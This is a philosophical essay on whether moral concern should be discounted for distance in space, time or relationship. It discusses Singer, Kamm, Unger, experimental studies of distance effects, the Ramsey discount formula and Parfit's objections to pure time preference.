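# Spheres of moral concern: should moral weight shrink with distance and delay?

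## What it means to discount moral concern

To discount moral concern is to give a being's welfare less weight in a moral decision because that being is distant in space, time, or social relationship. Nearly everyone acts as if distance matters. Parents spend more on their own children than on other people's, and governments spend far more at home than abroad. Philosophers disagree about whether distance justifies any of this. Some think nearness strengthens a claim to help, while others defend impartiality, the principle that equal welfare counts equally wherever and whenever it occurs.

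Suppose a woman in Leeds can pay either for an operation that restores the sight of a man on her street or for the same operation for five people in Malawi. Each operation would add 10 units of welfare to a life, and she is certain that all of them would work. If she counts everyone's welfare in full, she should pay for the operations in Malawi, which would add 50 units rather than 10. If she counts the welfare of people that far away at a tenth, those 50 units count as only 5, and she should help her neighbour. The two options are equal if she counts distant welfare at one fifth. She and a friend could agree on every fact of the case and still disagree about what she should do. Many people who argue over Peter Singer's example of the child drowning in a pond are in the same position.

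They disagree about moral weight, the number by which one multiplies a being's welfare when comparing outcomes. A moral patient is a being whose welfare counts morally in its own right. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better; the simplest kind multiplies each moral patient's welfare by its weight and adds up the results. A discount function turns a distance or a delay into a moral weight. By convention it starts at 1. In Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, for example, welfare now has a weight of 1, and the rate of pure time preference is the proportional rate at which the weight declines. An agent's sphere of moral concern is the set of beings with more than zero moral weight for her, and its edge can be sharp or gradual.

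The forum post *Moral Mountains* illustrates moral weights with a request for help moving house, where the help is worth 10 units of welfare to whoever receives it. If a brother with a weight of 1 asks, helping makes sense as long as the helper loses less than 10 units of welfare. The threshold falls to 2.5 units for a cousin with a weight of a quarter, and to 0.1 for a coworker with a weight of a hundredth.

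A person who never gives to charity may still place the poor well inside her sphere of moral concern, because even a very small weight can decide a choice that affects many people. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications*, by kaarelh, gives the example of a country of ten million rich people with ten million poor people outside it. The rich are 100 times wealthier, and welfare grows with the logarithm of wealth, so $100 does about 100 times as much for a poor person as for a rich one. A rich citizen who gives everyone else the same small weight will donate $100 of her own only if that weight is above one hundredth. But a law that takes $100 from every rich citizen and gives it to the poor costs her the same $100 and helps ten million people, so she should vote for it if her weight for others is above roughly one in a billion.

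Discounting moral concern can describe how people do care or prescribe how they should. In *Moral Distance*, McGinn starts by describing moral concern as a "diminishing sphere" with the self at the centre, then family and friends, then strangers, and alien life in remote galaxies at the edge. McGinn then imagines someone who cares most about remote creatures and least about her family. McGinn thinks most people would consider her insane, but that it is hard to show that she is irrational, and just as hard to show that the usual order is irrational. This is a fairly weak defence of the usual order, since it leaves open whether anything justifies that order besides its coming naturally.

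### Who counts, how much, and who has to help

The claim that distant people count for less could be about who counts at all, how much each being counts, or how strong a particular agent's duty to help is.

An entity has moral status, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. Moral status therefore settles who counts, and some philosophers think it also comes in degrees, so that some entities count more than others. On this view, there may be a very strong reason not to kill a human adult and a weaker one not to kill a dog. But choosing to save one being over another doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in status. Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer both hold that death is much worse for an ordinary human adult than for most animals. A rescuer would then have a stronger reason to save the human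 than to save a rabbit, even if the welfare of both had the same weight, because the human has more to lose.

An agent's duty to someone is also distinct from that person's moral status. Everyone has a reason not to kill a child, which comes from the child's moral status, and the child's parent has an additional reason because he is the parent. It may be worse for him to kill his own child than a stranger's, but that would not show that the two children differ in moral status.

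The same difference arises with distance. The woman in Leeds could believe that curing five people in Malawi is the better outcome and still believe that she owes more to the man on her street. *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021) argues that nearness in time strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives, whatever one believes about which outcome is better. Lloyd also distinguishes a permission to favour the near from a requirement to do so, and argues for the requirement. An outcome can also be bad when nobody has a duty to prevent it. For example, nobody alive today can have a duty to prevent the Second World War, because nobody can now affect it, but its victims' suffering was no less bad. A weighted utility function can model either a belief about value or a belief about duty, which is probably one reason people confuse the two.

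### Pure discounting and discounting by proxy

Pure discounting means giving less moral weight because of distance or delay itself. Someone may also give less to distant people for other reasons. Aid may get lost on the way or cost more to deliver, or the recipients may be richer, so that the same money does less for them. In these cases, distance is a proxy for something that happens to go along with it. The test is to change only the distance, keeping certainty, cost and wealth fixed, and see whether the person still gives less.

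The charity evaluator GiveWell (2020) offers a case in which only the proxies are at work. GiveWell discounts future economic benefits at 4% a year, so that a 10% rise in someone's income 20 years from now counts for about 46% of the same rise today. The rate has these parts:

- 1.7% because GiveWell expects people to grow richer, and assumes that even a proportional rise in income then does less for them
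- 1.4% because an economic or political upheaval might stop the benefit from arriving
- 0.9% because early benefits such as better nutrition probably compound in ways the model leaves out
- 0% for pure time preference

GiveWell's 4% discount rate would fall to zero if incomes did not grow, the benefits were certain and nothing compounded, because it includes nothing for delay itself. GiveWell does not discount lives saved at all. The overall rate is a judgement call, and one of the two staff members who worked on it preferred 6%. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026) summarises expert evaluations of an outside review of the rate. The evaluators agreed that delay itself should add nothing to the rate, but disputed other parts of the method.

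The Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, long used a discount rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years of a project. This combined 2% for growing wealth, 1% for catastrophic risk and 0.5% for pure time preference, which the guidance describes as impatience to have benefits now. At the full rate, a benefit 30 years away is worth about 36% of the same benefit today. With pure time preference alone, it would be worth 86%. Most of the discount therefore comes from growth and risk, not from giving later welfare less weight. The government has since cut the headline rate to 3% (University of York, 2026), following a review by two economists. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) changed the allowances for growth and risk but advised keeping the 0.5%, though they conceded that some accounts of welfare put pure time preference at zero and that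 good estimates of what the public wants are scarce.

Low giving is poor evidence of pure discounting, because an observer often cannot tell whether a donor gives foreigners' welfare little weight or expects aid to be wasted. In *Why World Redistribution Fails*, Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki compared actual foreign aid with the transfers that an optimal worldwide income tax would produce. They calculated that American policy implicitly gives a foreigner as little as 1/2000 of the weight it gives an American. But that figure is the weight on a foreigner's welfare multiplied by the share of aid that is not wasted. A government that weighted foreigners' welfare at 1/2000 and expected no waste would give the same amount as a fully impartial government that expected 99.95% of the money to be wasted.

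Some proxies are moral considerations rather than practical ones like waste. As Lloyd describes it, Mogensen's defence of discounting the future is that the present generation has a stronger duty to care for its closer kin than for its remote descendants, and kinship becomes more remote with time. Duncan Purves, whom Lloyd also discusses, appeals to the fact that people in the far future will more often owe their existence to the policy that burdens them. Both reasons are moral, but they concern something other than time itself. If the kinship were equally close, Mogensen's argument would give no discount. Lloyd's own view is a pure one, on which nearness in time always strengthens these duties.

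### Agent-relative and agent-neutral value

A reason or value is agent-neutral if it is the same for every agent, and agent-relative if it differs from one agent to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates this distinction, which goes back to Thomas Nagel, with a phone call. Suppose I have reason to phone a friend because the call would make someone happy. I would have just as much reason to phone a stranger, because the principle is that if an act will make someone happy, then person *p* has reason to promote it. But suppose my reason is that the call would make *my friend* happy. Then the principle is that if an act will make *p*'s friend happy, *p* has reason to promote it. This reason is agent-relative because the condition now refers to *p*. Derek Parfit, who coined both terms, called a theory agent-neutral if it gives all agents common aims,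 and agent-relative if it gives different agents different aims.

Discounting by distance is normally agent-relative, because distance is measured from the person making the judgment. Suppose Ada in Lagos and Luis in Lima both give half weight to anyone across the ocean. One plan would save five people in Lagos and another would save four in Lima. Ada scores the plans at 5 and 2, and Luis scores them at 2.5 and 4. They rank the plans in opposite orders even though they follow the same rule and know the same facts. If both were impartial, they would prefer the Lagos plan. One could make a distance discount agent-neutral by measuring everyone's distance from a fixed point such as Greenwich, but it is hard to think of a reason for choosing any particular point.

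### Four shapes a sphere can take

How fast moral weight falls matters as much as whether it falls. In the table, *d* is distance in any unit, and the numbers are only illustrative.

| Shape | Weight at distance *d* | *d* = 1 | *d* = 10 | *d* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp cutoff | 1 up to *d* = 5, then 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential decay | (1/2)^*d* | 0.5 | 0.001 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Power law | 1/(1 + *d*) | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
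| Decay to a floor | 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)^*d* | 0.55 | 0.101 | 0.1 |

With a sharp cutoff, everyone inside the edge counts fully and nobody outside counts at all, so one person just inside outweighs any number just outside. Under exponential decay, each extra unit of distance removes the same fraction of the remaining weight, here a half. A power law starts out similarly but has a much longer tail, and at large distances the weight halves only when the distance doubles. The 1 in the formula keeps the weight finite at zero distance. McGinn compares moral obligation to gravity, which does follow a power law, though McGinn probably means only that obligation weakens with distance. In the last shape, the weight falls at first and then levels off above zero.

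The differences are large when many people are involved. On the exponential row, a billion people 30 units away count for slightly less in total than one person at hand. On the power-law row, this happens only at about a billion units. On the last row, eleven people at any distance outweigh one person nearby. Lloyd finds it extremely implausible that any delay could justify saving one person today over a billion later, and so rejects exponential decay for the duty to save in favour of a floor. The same argument would rule out the power law, since its weights also approach zero. Lloyd's second reason for the floor is that people owe something to everyone, and any special duty that comes from nearness is added to this general duty. Someone who thinks that all duties are special will not accept this. The shape of the discount also determines whether the weighted welfare of infinitely many beings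 can add up to a finite total.

### The moral circle

The phrase "moral circle" usually refers to the kinds of being that count morally. In the 2nd century, the Stoic philosopher Hierocles described social circles around a person, with stronger duties towards the closest. The historian William Lecky wrote of a widening circle of benevolence in 1869, and Singer made the image popular in 1981. *Moral circle expansion* (Anthis and Paez, 2021) defines expansion as a community giving more moral consideration to a number of entities than it did at some earlier time, when it gave them "less than full moral consideration". The definition is deliberately neutral about the criterion of membership, which could be sentience, rationality or merely being alive, and about whether an expansion is good.

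Kind and distance are different dimensions, although writers often combine them. Anthis and Paez call the circle a "multidimensional gradient" that includes physical and social proximity as well as similarity to oneself, and McGinn counts psychological similarity as a form of distance. Combining them may well describe how people feel accurately, but it makes arguments hard to assess. McGinn's example of a being with a weak claim is a jellyfish-like creature in a remote galaxy two million years from now, which differs from a human neighbour in kind, place, time and relationship. If its claim seems weak, we cannot tell from the example which difference is responsible. We could test the effect of kind almost on its own with a jellyfish in a tank in the next room, and the effect of distance with a human being in the remote galaxy.

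## Does physical distance weaken the duty to help?

The philosophical debate about distance grew out of the 1971 refugee crisis in East Bengal. Poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, but the world had given only about £65 million. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) argued that people in rich countries were wrong not to give far more, and that their distance from Bengal was no excuse.

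### Singer's argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving up things that matter much less, such as new clothes they don't need.
4. They therefore ought to give the money away, and it is wrong of them not to.

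Singer also offers a weaker version of the second premise, on which we ought to prevent something *very* bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant next to a death. On the stronger version, a donor may have to keep giving until another pound would cause her as much suffering as it relieved, whereas on the weaker one she can stop once giving more would mean sacrificing something morally significant. Singer thinks even the weaker version is enough to condemn the response to Bengal.

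Distance plays no part in either version, so a neighbour's child ten yards away and a stranger ten thousand miles away have the same claim to help. Singer defends this only briefly. He accepts that people are more likely to help someone close by, but thinks this doesn't show whom they ought to help. He adds that any principle of impartiality, universalizability or equality forbids discriminating against people merely because they are far away. But "everyone should help those nearest to them first" is a universal principle, and so is "parents should feed their own children first". Equality supports his view better, but someone can believe that a distant child's life is worth as much as a near one's and still think she has a stronger duty to the near one.

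Singer accepts that distance can matter indirectly. A helper may be better able to judge what people nearby need and to get it to them, which would be a reason to help them first. He thought this was no longer much of a reason by 1971, since relief organisations had expert staff who could direct aid to a refugee in Bengal almost as effectively as a donor could help someone on her own block. In *Outsiders*, Singer (2004) wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had disputed his claim about distance in itself.

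He also denies that a duty shrinks because many other people could help. A child drowning in a pond has no weaker claim on a passer-by because other people are standing around doing nothing. Suppose £5 from everyone in a position to give would be enough for the refugees. It would follow that nobody has to give more than £5 only if everyone else were going to give £5. They aren't, so a larger gift will prevent more suffering.

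Peter Unger extended the argument in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996). In one of his cases, the driver of a vintage sedan comes across a wounded man at a deserted crossroads, and helping him would ruin the car's expensive upholstery. It seems obvious that the driver must help. Hartford's *Fellow Strangers* (2021) compares this with an email asking for $50 to save the life of a child in Yemen. Most people would feel free to delete the email, even if they knew the donation would work.

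Unger thinks people judge such cases so differently mainly because of salience, meaning how conspicuous the need is. In another of his cases, a holidaymaker arrives at a bungalow and finds a plea from a local charity for money to save sick and dying children, some of them next door. Unger thinks we don't intuitively judge it wrong to ignore the plea, although the children are very close. (Hartford and the philosopher Fiona Woollard disagree, and would judge the holidaymaker more harshly than someone in a distant country.) Unger also points to a sense of futility. Rescuing the man at the crossroads seems to solve the whole problem, while a donation barely reduces world poverty. But the rescue doesn't end dire need in the world either, and the donation solves the whole problem for whoever receives it. Unger concludes that salience and futility have a large psychological effect but no moral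 weight.

### Kamm's Near Alone and Far Alone cases

Frances Kamm disagrees with both of them and holds that nearness itself can matter. Singer's examples can't settle this, because the pond differs from Bengal in many ways besides distance. Kamm therefore constructed two cases that are as alike as possible apart from distance. The lecture notes *Singer vs Kamm on Distance* quote them from her book *Intricate Ethics*. In Near Alone, a visitor to a foreign country walks past a pond in which many children are drowning. She can save one of them by putting the $500 in her pocket into a machine that triggers rescue equipment. In Far Alone, the children are drowning in a distant part of the same country, and she can save one by putting her $500 into the same kind of machine.

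| What might differ | The pond and Bengal | Near Alone and Far Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Home, abroad | Foreign in both |
| People in need | One, millions | Many in both, of whom she can save one |
| Other possible helpers | None, millions | None in both |
| What helping takes | Wading in, sending money | $500 in a machine in both |
| Chance of success | High, less certain | Certain in both |
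| How the helper knows | She sees the child, she hears of the refugees | She sees the children, she knows of the children |

Kamm's intuition is that the visitor has a strong obligation in Near Alone and a weaker one, if any, in Far Alone. The last row of the table shows an obvious problem with this comparison, since the visitor sees the children in Near Alone but only knows about them in Far Alone. Kamm noticed that the need was more salient in Near Alone and considered versions in which it was salient in both. She concluded that nearness, not salience, gives rise to the sense of strong obligation, and that proximity "can alter our obligation to aid."

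This conclusion concerns only the strength of a duty, and doesn't imply that a distant child's welfare has less moral weight. Kamm also distinguishes the claim that some kind of proximity matters from the claim that every difference in distance matters. Someone could accept that being at the scene strengthens a duty but deny that a victim 5,000 miles away has a better claim than one 10,000 miles away. A discount function that falls with every mile would need the second claim.

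Kamm thinks we need a theory of why distance should matter, not just an intuition about cases. Hers starts from the view that people may give their own interests and projects more weight than these would have from an impartial standpoint. Kamm suggests that someone who uses this permission may take on a duty in return to look after what is associated with her, such as "the area near her means." She offers this only as a possibility. The duty also depends on using the permission, so a donor who never favoured herself, and gave away everything she could on impartial grounds, would apparently owe nothing extra to the child in front of her. I doubt many people who share Kamm's intuition would accept that.

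### Experiments that separate distance from directness

In *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation* (2013), the psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann tested whether nearness explains the intuition. Earlier studies had confounded distance with how effective the help would be, whether the helper had to travel, how salient the need was, and whether helper and victim belonged to the same group. Nagel and Waldmann ran a series of experiments to separate distance from these factors, and found that the most important confounder was informational directness, or how directly the potential helper is exposed to the victim's suffering.

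People usually learn of nearby emergencies more directly than distant ones, but not always. Someone might learn from a text message that a child is drowning in the next valley, and watch on live video as another child drowns on a different continent. If distance matters in itself, she should feel more obligated to the child in the next valley, at least when she learns of both children in the same way.

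Nagel and Waldmann presented Kamm's cases to participants. According to *Singer vs Kamm on Distance*, they found that people may feel slightly more obligated in Near Alone than in Far Alone, but that the difference came from directness. When directness was held constant, distance had no detectable effect on ratings of obligation, "despite considerable statistical power." Statistical power matters here because a small study can easily miss a real effect. Nagel and Waldmann still left open that further work might find an effect of distance.

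The lecture notes conclude that the results undermine Singer as well as Kamm, since both rely on the premise that distance explains why people judge the cases differently. This seems right about Kamm because, even if she trusts her own careful judgments over a poll, she also made a claim about what produces "our intuition", which the experiments tested. She had considered the suggestion that proximity is only a heuristic for other morally significant factors, but doubted that those factors could explain why proximity seems important.

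The objection to Singer is much weaker because it applies only to a popular version of his argument, in which people's judgments are inconsistent because distance affects them. His 1972 argument needs only the principle about preventing bad things, and Singer states there that how people actually judge has nothing to do with whether his conclusion is valid. If anything, the experiments support his view, since participants seem to agree with him about distance when they consider it on its own. The results also fit Unger's guess that people were responding to something like salience.

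Later studies have found effects of distance, though none of them isolates it as well. Marshall and Wilks (2024), in *Does Distance Matter?*, asked about 400 American adults and children aged five to nine whether one stranger would "have to" help another. The strangers lived either within walking distance or a flight apart, and were either socially similar or different. Combining both of their experiments, the estimated probabilities of answering yes were:

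| Group | Strangers near each other | Strangers far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Younger children (about 6) | 64% | 50% |
| Older children (about 8) | 29% | 6% |
| Adults | 8% | 2% |

Distance made a difference in every group. Social similarity doesn't seem to explain this, because in the first experiment the pattern by age was much the same for similar and dissimilar strangers. But Marshall and Wilks acknowledge that they did not control for informational directness, and that participants may have thought it easier to help someone nearby. Their pictures probably encouraged that thought, with a pavement between the near strangers and a plane, a suitcase and a ticket between the distant ones. One child explained a "no" by saying that the strangers lived very far apart and "I don't think they can meet." The researchers also deliberately left out what kind of help the person needed. This may be why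 so few adults saw any duty, and it makes the results a poor guide to what people think about a drowning child.

Two German students, Bastian Göbbels and Marina Hinkel, surveyed 630 people, and Bauer (2025) reports the results in *Teaching Experimental Philosophy to Beginners (Part 3)*. Each participant read one of twelve versions of a story about a child with a failing kidney and said whether they would donate a kidney or, in other versions, a third of their income for two years. Participants were as willing to help a child elsewhere in their federal state as one in their neighbourhood (χ² ≈ 0.03), but less willing to help a child in a far-away country in the Global South (χ² ≈ 7.6, p < 0.01). If distance itself reduced willingness to help, one would expect at least some decline within the state. The lower willingness to help abroad looks more like an effect of nationality, or of doubts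 about whether the help would work. The published results also concern what people said they would do, which may differ from what they think they ought to do.

Distance may matter more to judgments about harming people than about helping them. PsyPost's *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* describes an experiment in which participants were more willing to make the utilitarian choice when they perceived more distance, even though the action was the same. Closeness also intensified their negative and moral emotions. But people can be more reluctant to sacrifice someone nearby and still have an equal duty to rescue people everywhere.

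### McGinn's defence of distance as one factor among several

One could accept all of these experiments and still think that distance matters as part of a larger whole. McGinn defends an overall ordering of moral concern, from oneself and one's family outwards, but doesn't claim that distance matters much by itself. He suggests that separation in space and time may merely correlate with the closeness of a relationship, which could be the underlying factor.

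McGinn imagines a woman who cares most for the remotest creatures. Neither she nor we could easily prove the other's ordering irrational, and McGinn thinks this is enough to resist the demand for equal consideration. He adds that humans may be psychologically incapable of caring about everyone equally, and that if so, they have no duty to. He also asks who could marry someone who systematically favoured the remote, and what would happen to family life if parents gave every child in the world the same attention as their own.

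These considerations support partiality to friends and family much better than they support partiality to whoever is nearby. A sailor need not love his wife any less when he is far from home, and a parent who gives a stranger in Bengal the same priority as a stranger in the next town does not threaten family life. The appeal to psychological necessity also looks doubtful when applied to strangers. The younger children in Marshall and Wilks's experiments distinguished much less between near and distant strangers than the older children did. This finding concerns judgments rather than feelings, but it suggests that people learn at least some of the tendency to rank near strangers above distant ones.

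### Contact with a situation

If people respond to directness rather than distance, perhaps the duty to help comes from contact with the victim. Hartford discusses two philosophers who defend versions of this view. Soran Reader holds that any actual connection between two people, including physical presence, can create an obligation. Woollard holds that people must help, even at great sacrifice, when they are personally involved in a crisis. On her account, nearness, a personal encounter, or being the only person able to help is enough to make someone involved.

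*More Drowning Children*, a 2025 Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, gives several cases in which people are in contact despite being far apart. In one, a surgeon is using a robot to operate on a patient in China when a medical student in the operating theatre starts to choke. Only the surgeon can save the student, using the robot, but this would make the surgeon late for lunch. In another, a woman in New York is talking to two people in Dublin through a video installation at 3 a.m. when one of them starts to choke. The other doesn't know the Heimlich manoeuvre. The New Yorker does, but it is cold and she wants to go home. It seems obvious that both the surgeon and the New Yorker should help, even from thousands of miles away.

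Kamm could answer the surgeon case by saying that people have a duty to look after the area near their means, and that the surgeon's robot, which is right next to the student, is part of her means. This answer is harder to apply to the New Yorker, who has only her voice and a public art installation. The view that contact matters can easily explain both cases, since the helper sees the emergency as it happens and nobody else can deal with it.

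Alexander then considers the "Copenhagen interpretation of ethics", a term from a now-deleted essay for the view that a person becomes responsible for a problem by touching it and can escape responsibility by staying away. He imagines a cabin downstream of a vast city, where the current carries a drowning child past every hour. Someone who has to live there for a few months saves one child a day. Years later, back home, she sees a single child drowning in the local river, and she would have to give up ten times as much to save that child as she did for any rescue at the cabin. Alexander thinks most people would excuse her for letting the 37th child at the cabin drown but not for abandoning the child at home, even though she is equally in contact with both.

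Alexander's explanation is that the first rescue brings pride and admiration and later ones don't, so refusing the first shows a complete lack of moral sense. A simpler explanation is that the rescues in the cabin case are too much to ask of one person. Alexander rejects this because demanding dozens of rescues a day would still seem harsh even if the person had enough time left for everything else. I'm not sure that rules it out, since several hours of rescue work every day is a heavy burden for anyone. Either way, contact alone doesn't predict the difference.

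A more serious problem is that people can often avoid contact without helping anyone. Suppose the cabin's owner can spend $525 either on moving it out of earshot of the river, which would save nobody, or on curing a distant acquaintance's rare disease. Or suppose that a new dam will send the drowning children past a man's house, and a lobbyist owes him one favour. The lobbyist can get the river diverted, in which case just as many children will die somewhere else, or get the city to hire a part-time lifeguard who would save half of them. If contact creates the duty, diverting the river would free him from it. A believer in contact could reply that a duty may depend on contact without giving anyone good reason to avoid contact, just as promises create duties but people don't need to avoid making them. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't explain why using the favour on the river seems so much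 worse than using it on the lifeguard, whereas the number of children saved easily does.

Alexander's own account gives nearness a practical role. Borrowing from John Rawls, he asks what people would agree to if they didn't know who they were going to be. They would agree that everyone who could afford it should pay into a common fund for people in terrible situations, wherever they lived. For emergencies the fund couldn't reach in time, they would appoint whoever was closest, much as a police force sends the nearest officer. Nearness would help determine who acts without affecting who deserves to be saved. But no such fund exists, and Alexander concludes that giving as if it did is virtuous but not obligatory. He agrees with Singer about distance but reaches a much weaker conclusion about giving.

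### Distance and blame

Another explanation is that the intuitions concern blame. Hartford argues that distance may not affect whether it is wrong to let someone die, but may still greatly affect how blameworthy a person is for doing it. Wrongness and blame don't always match. If parents in a cult poison their children after years of manipulation, they do something terribly wrong, but we may not blame them fully.

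Hartford relies on the view that blame responds to a lack of concern for other people, and that how much concern we owe them depends on our relationship to them. Strangers on the other side of the world can expect little more from us than not to be harmed. An encounter changes this even when almost nothing is at stake. Someone who lets a library door slam in a stranger's face has been rude, and the stranger can reasonably resent it, though a minute earlier he could have expected nothing from her. An encounter with someone who is drowning can matter much more. Compassion also comes very easily when someone is suffering in front of us, so a person who feels none must be unusually callous. Hartford also draws on Richard Arneson, who argues that social convention makes it easier to do what is right in near cases than in distant ones, and that people are less blameworthy when they had less opportunity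 to do right.

Her main example is Tomas, a Norwegian who retires to a mansion in a desperately poor part of South East Asia. He imports delicacies from Europe while people around him die of malnutrition and infection. When friends in Oslo ask how he can bear it, he replies that they do nothing for these people either, and that their distance is no excuse. If distance is irrelevant to what people ought to do, Tomas is right that his friends act as wrongly as he does. Hartford's proposal allows us to say that he is still more to blame, because he sees the suffering every day and remains unmoved.

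The proposal also helps with an objection to Singer. Someone walks past a drowning stranger to get to a meeting that will earn her $1,000, which she will use to save ten lives abroad. Singer's principle seems to require this, and most people find it repellent. Hartford asks us to imagine the same choice made in anguish by someone who longs to save everyone. The decision no longer seems so clearly wrong, which suggests that part of our disgust was at the coldness we had assumed. I think some of that disgust remains, which may be a sign that people believe in a real duty to the person in front of them.

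Alexander's cases also raise a difficulty for Hartford. The man by the dammed river saves one child a day and offers to pay 80% of the cost of a lifeguard. His neighbour, who lives out of earshot, calls him a monster for not doing more and refuses to pay the other 20%. In the man's place, the neighbour would save nobody. The neighbour seems obviously worse, although only the man by the river has let children drown in front of him. By the same reasoning, if Tomas's friends would behave exactly as he does once they moved in next door, it is hard to see why they are better people. Hartford can reply that people are to blame only for what they have actually done, and that Tomas has failed people who had a claim on his concern. But then his friends avoid blame mainly because they live too far away to be in his situation, where they would act as he did.

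### What the intuitions support

When people compare cases that differ only in distance, they do not seem to think distance weakens the duty to help. This removes most of the support for reducing the duty because of distance alone, since the main argument for doing so began from the intuition that nearness matters, and Kamm's theory of why it should matter is tentative. But it doesn't establish Singer's conclusion, because a person can treat near and distant strangers alike by thinking she owes little to either.

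The intuitions give some support to the idea that a direct encounter strengthens the duty, or at least increases the blame for ignoring it. Suppose the woman in Leeds has never met the man on her street who needs the operation, but has spent months talking by video to the five people in Malawi. She would probably feel a stronger pull to help the five. She could weaken that pull by no longer taking their calls, but it is hard to believe she would then owe them less.

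## Does distance in time reduce moral weight?

Some governments discount welfare according to how far in the future it occurs, though they do not discount it for physical distance. The British Treasury, for example, applies a rate of 0.5% a year for pure time preference. Most moral philosophers think this rate should be zero, but many economists disagree.

### The Ramsey formula

Economists usually analyse the discount rate with a formula that they trace to Frank Ramsey's 1928 paper on saving, although it doesn't appear there in this form:

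*r* = δ + η*g*

- *r* is the social discount rate, the lowest risk-free return that a project must earn to be worth paying for out of today's consumption.
- *g* is the yearly growth rate of consumption.
- η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If consumption rises by 1%, the value of a little more falls by about η%.
- δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, the yearly rate at which the weight on welfare itself falls.

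If consumption grows by 2% a year, η is 1.5 and δ is 1%, then *r* is 4%, and three of those four percentage points come from growth. If growth stopped, *r* would fall to 1%, the value of δ.

The economist William Nordhaus treated η as a measure of aversion to inequality between generations and recommended a fairly high value. Nicholas Stern and Chris Taylor replied that if η were 3, someone with a fifth of a rich person's resources would benefit 5³ = 125 times as much from an extra pound as the rich person would. Transferring money from the richer person to the poorer one would then be worthwhile even if more than 99% of it were lost on the way. They asked whether Nordhaus wanted transfers on that scale today. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude from this exchange that concern about inequality belongs in δ instead, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*.

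Nordhaus and Stern also disagreed about δ, which Nordhaus set at 1.5% and Stern at 0.1%. Stern's rate was above zero only to allow for the risk of human extinction. Welfare a century from now therefore has a weight of about 0.23 for Nordhaus and 0.90 for Stern. Mogensen traces their dispute over how fast to cut emissions mainly to discounting.

With a constant rate, (1 + δ)^*t* deaths in *t* years count as much as one death now:

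| δ | Deaths in 100 years equal to one now | Deaths in 500 years equal to one now |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7 | 145 |
| 1.5% | 4.4 | 1,710 |
| 5% | 132 | 39 billion |

If δ were 5%, one person's death today would be worse than the deaths in 500 years of more than four times as many people as are alive now. Ramsey called a positive δ "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a "weakness of the imagination". He may have been less sure in private. In another piece, which Beard and Kaczmarek quote, he wrote that he saw the world in perspective, in time as well as in space, and that the eventual death of everything had almost no present value at compound discount.

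### Parfit's replies to the usual justifications

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), Parfit considered six arguments for a social discount rate and rejected them all. He accepted that most of them rest on something morally relevant that roughly correlates with time. But he thought we should discount for that thing directly, because a discount for time misstates our reasons and gives the wrong result whenever the correlation fails.

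Some argue that a democratic government should discount the future because its voters do. Parfit replies that whether a government should obey its voters is a separate question from whether they are right. If most voters wanted an aggressive war and didn't care about the foreigners it would kill, that would not show that their indifference was justified. The same reply applies to economists who infer δ from market interest rates, since measuring savers' impatience does not show that it is justified.

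Another argument for discounting is that predictions about the distant future are less certain. Parfit agrees that we should give less weight to predictions that are more likely to be false. But certainty doesn't decline by a fixed percentage a year, and some predictions become more certain with time. For example, everyone now alive is more likely to be dead by 2200 than by 2050. Parfit imagines a leak of radiation in 400 years. We might expect it to cause far fewer deaths than a leak next year, because someone may have found a remedy by then, but any deaths that did occur would be just as bad. He says that at a discount rate of 5% a year, a single death next year outweighs a billion deaths in 400 years. The correct figure is about 300 million, but that hardly makes the rate more acceptable.

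Extinction is a special case because it needs to happen only once to prevent all later welfare. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, as Stern assumes, humanity has about a 61% chance of surviving for 500 years. Beard and Kaczmarek would include this risk in δ, while Parfit would include it in the estimate of each outcome. Beard and Kaczmarek concede that the difference is partly terminological.

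Economists also defend discounting by appealing to opportunity costs. Someone who receives £100 now can invest it and have more in twenty years, but people can't invest most kinds of welfare. If an airport destroys a beautiful stretch of countryside, people lose the pleasure of walking there every year, and they could never have invested next year's walks to get more walks later. Parfit also considers a policy that will cause genetic deformities. If the government is going to compensate each affected child, it can set aside less money today for a child born in twenty years than for one born next year. The later deformity is cheaper to compensate for but just as bad. If the government isn't going to pay, the saving is irrelevant, but a planner who has already included it in the discount rate may not notice.

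Future people will probably be richer, but the formula already accounts for that in η*g*. Some may be poorer than we are, and a discount for time would reduce their claims too. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that we should also ask who would otherwise bear the burden. Helping today's poor would have required large sacrifices from the Victorians, whereas today's billionaires could do it easily, and people in the future may be richer still. This is a reasonable argument for leaving some problems to our successors, but it depends on their wealth, not on when they live.

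The economist Kenneth Arrow worried that impartiality would demand too much. He calculated that if δ were zero and the future endless, people ought to save at least two thirds of their income, which he found "incredible and unacceptable". Parfit answers that we should then limit how much any generation has to sacrifice. Suppose we could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one much later, and either would require the same sacrifice from us. Under a discount rate, preventing the minor one could still count as the better choice. Beard and Kaczmarek think such a choice is too unlikely to matter, since later people will usually have their own chance to avert the later catastrophe. They may be right about how often it arises, but Parfit needs only one case to show that a limit on sacrifice differs from a discount rate.

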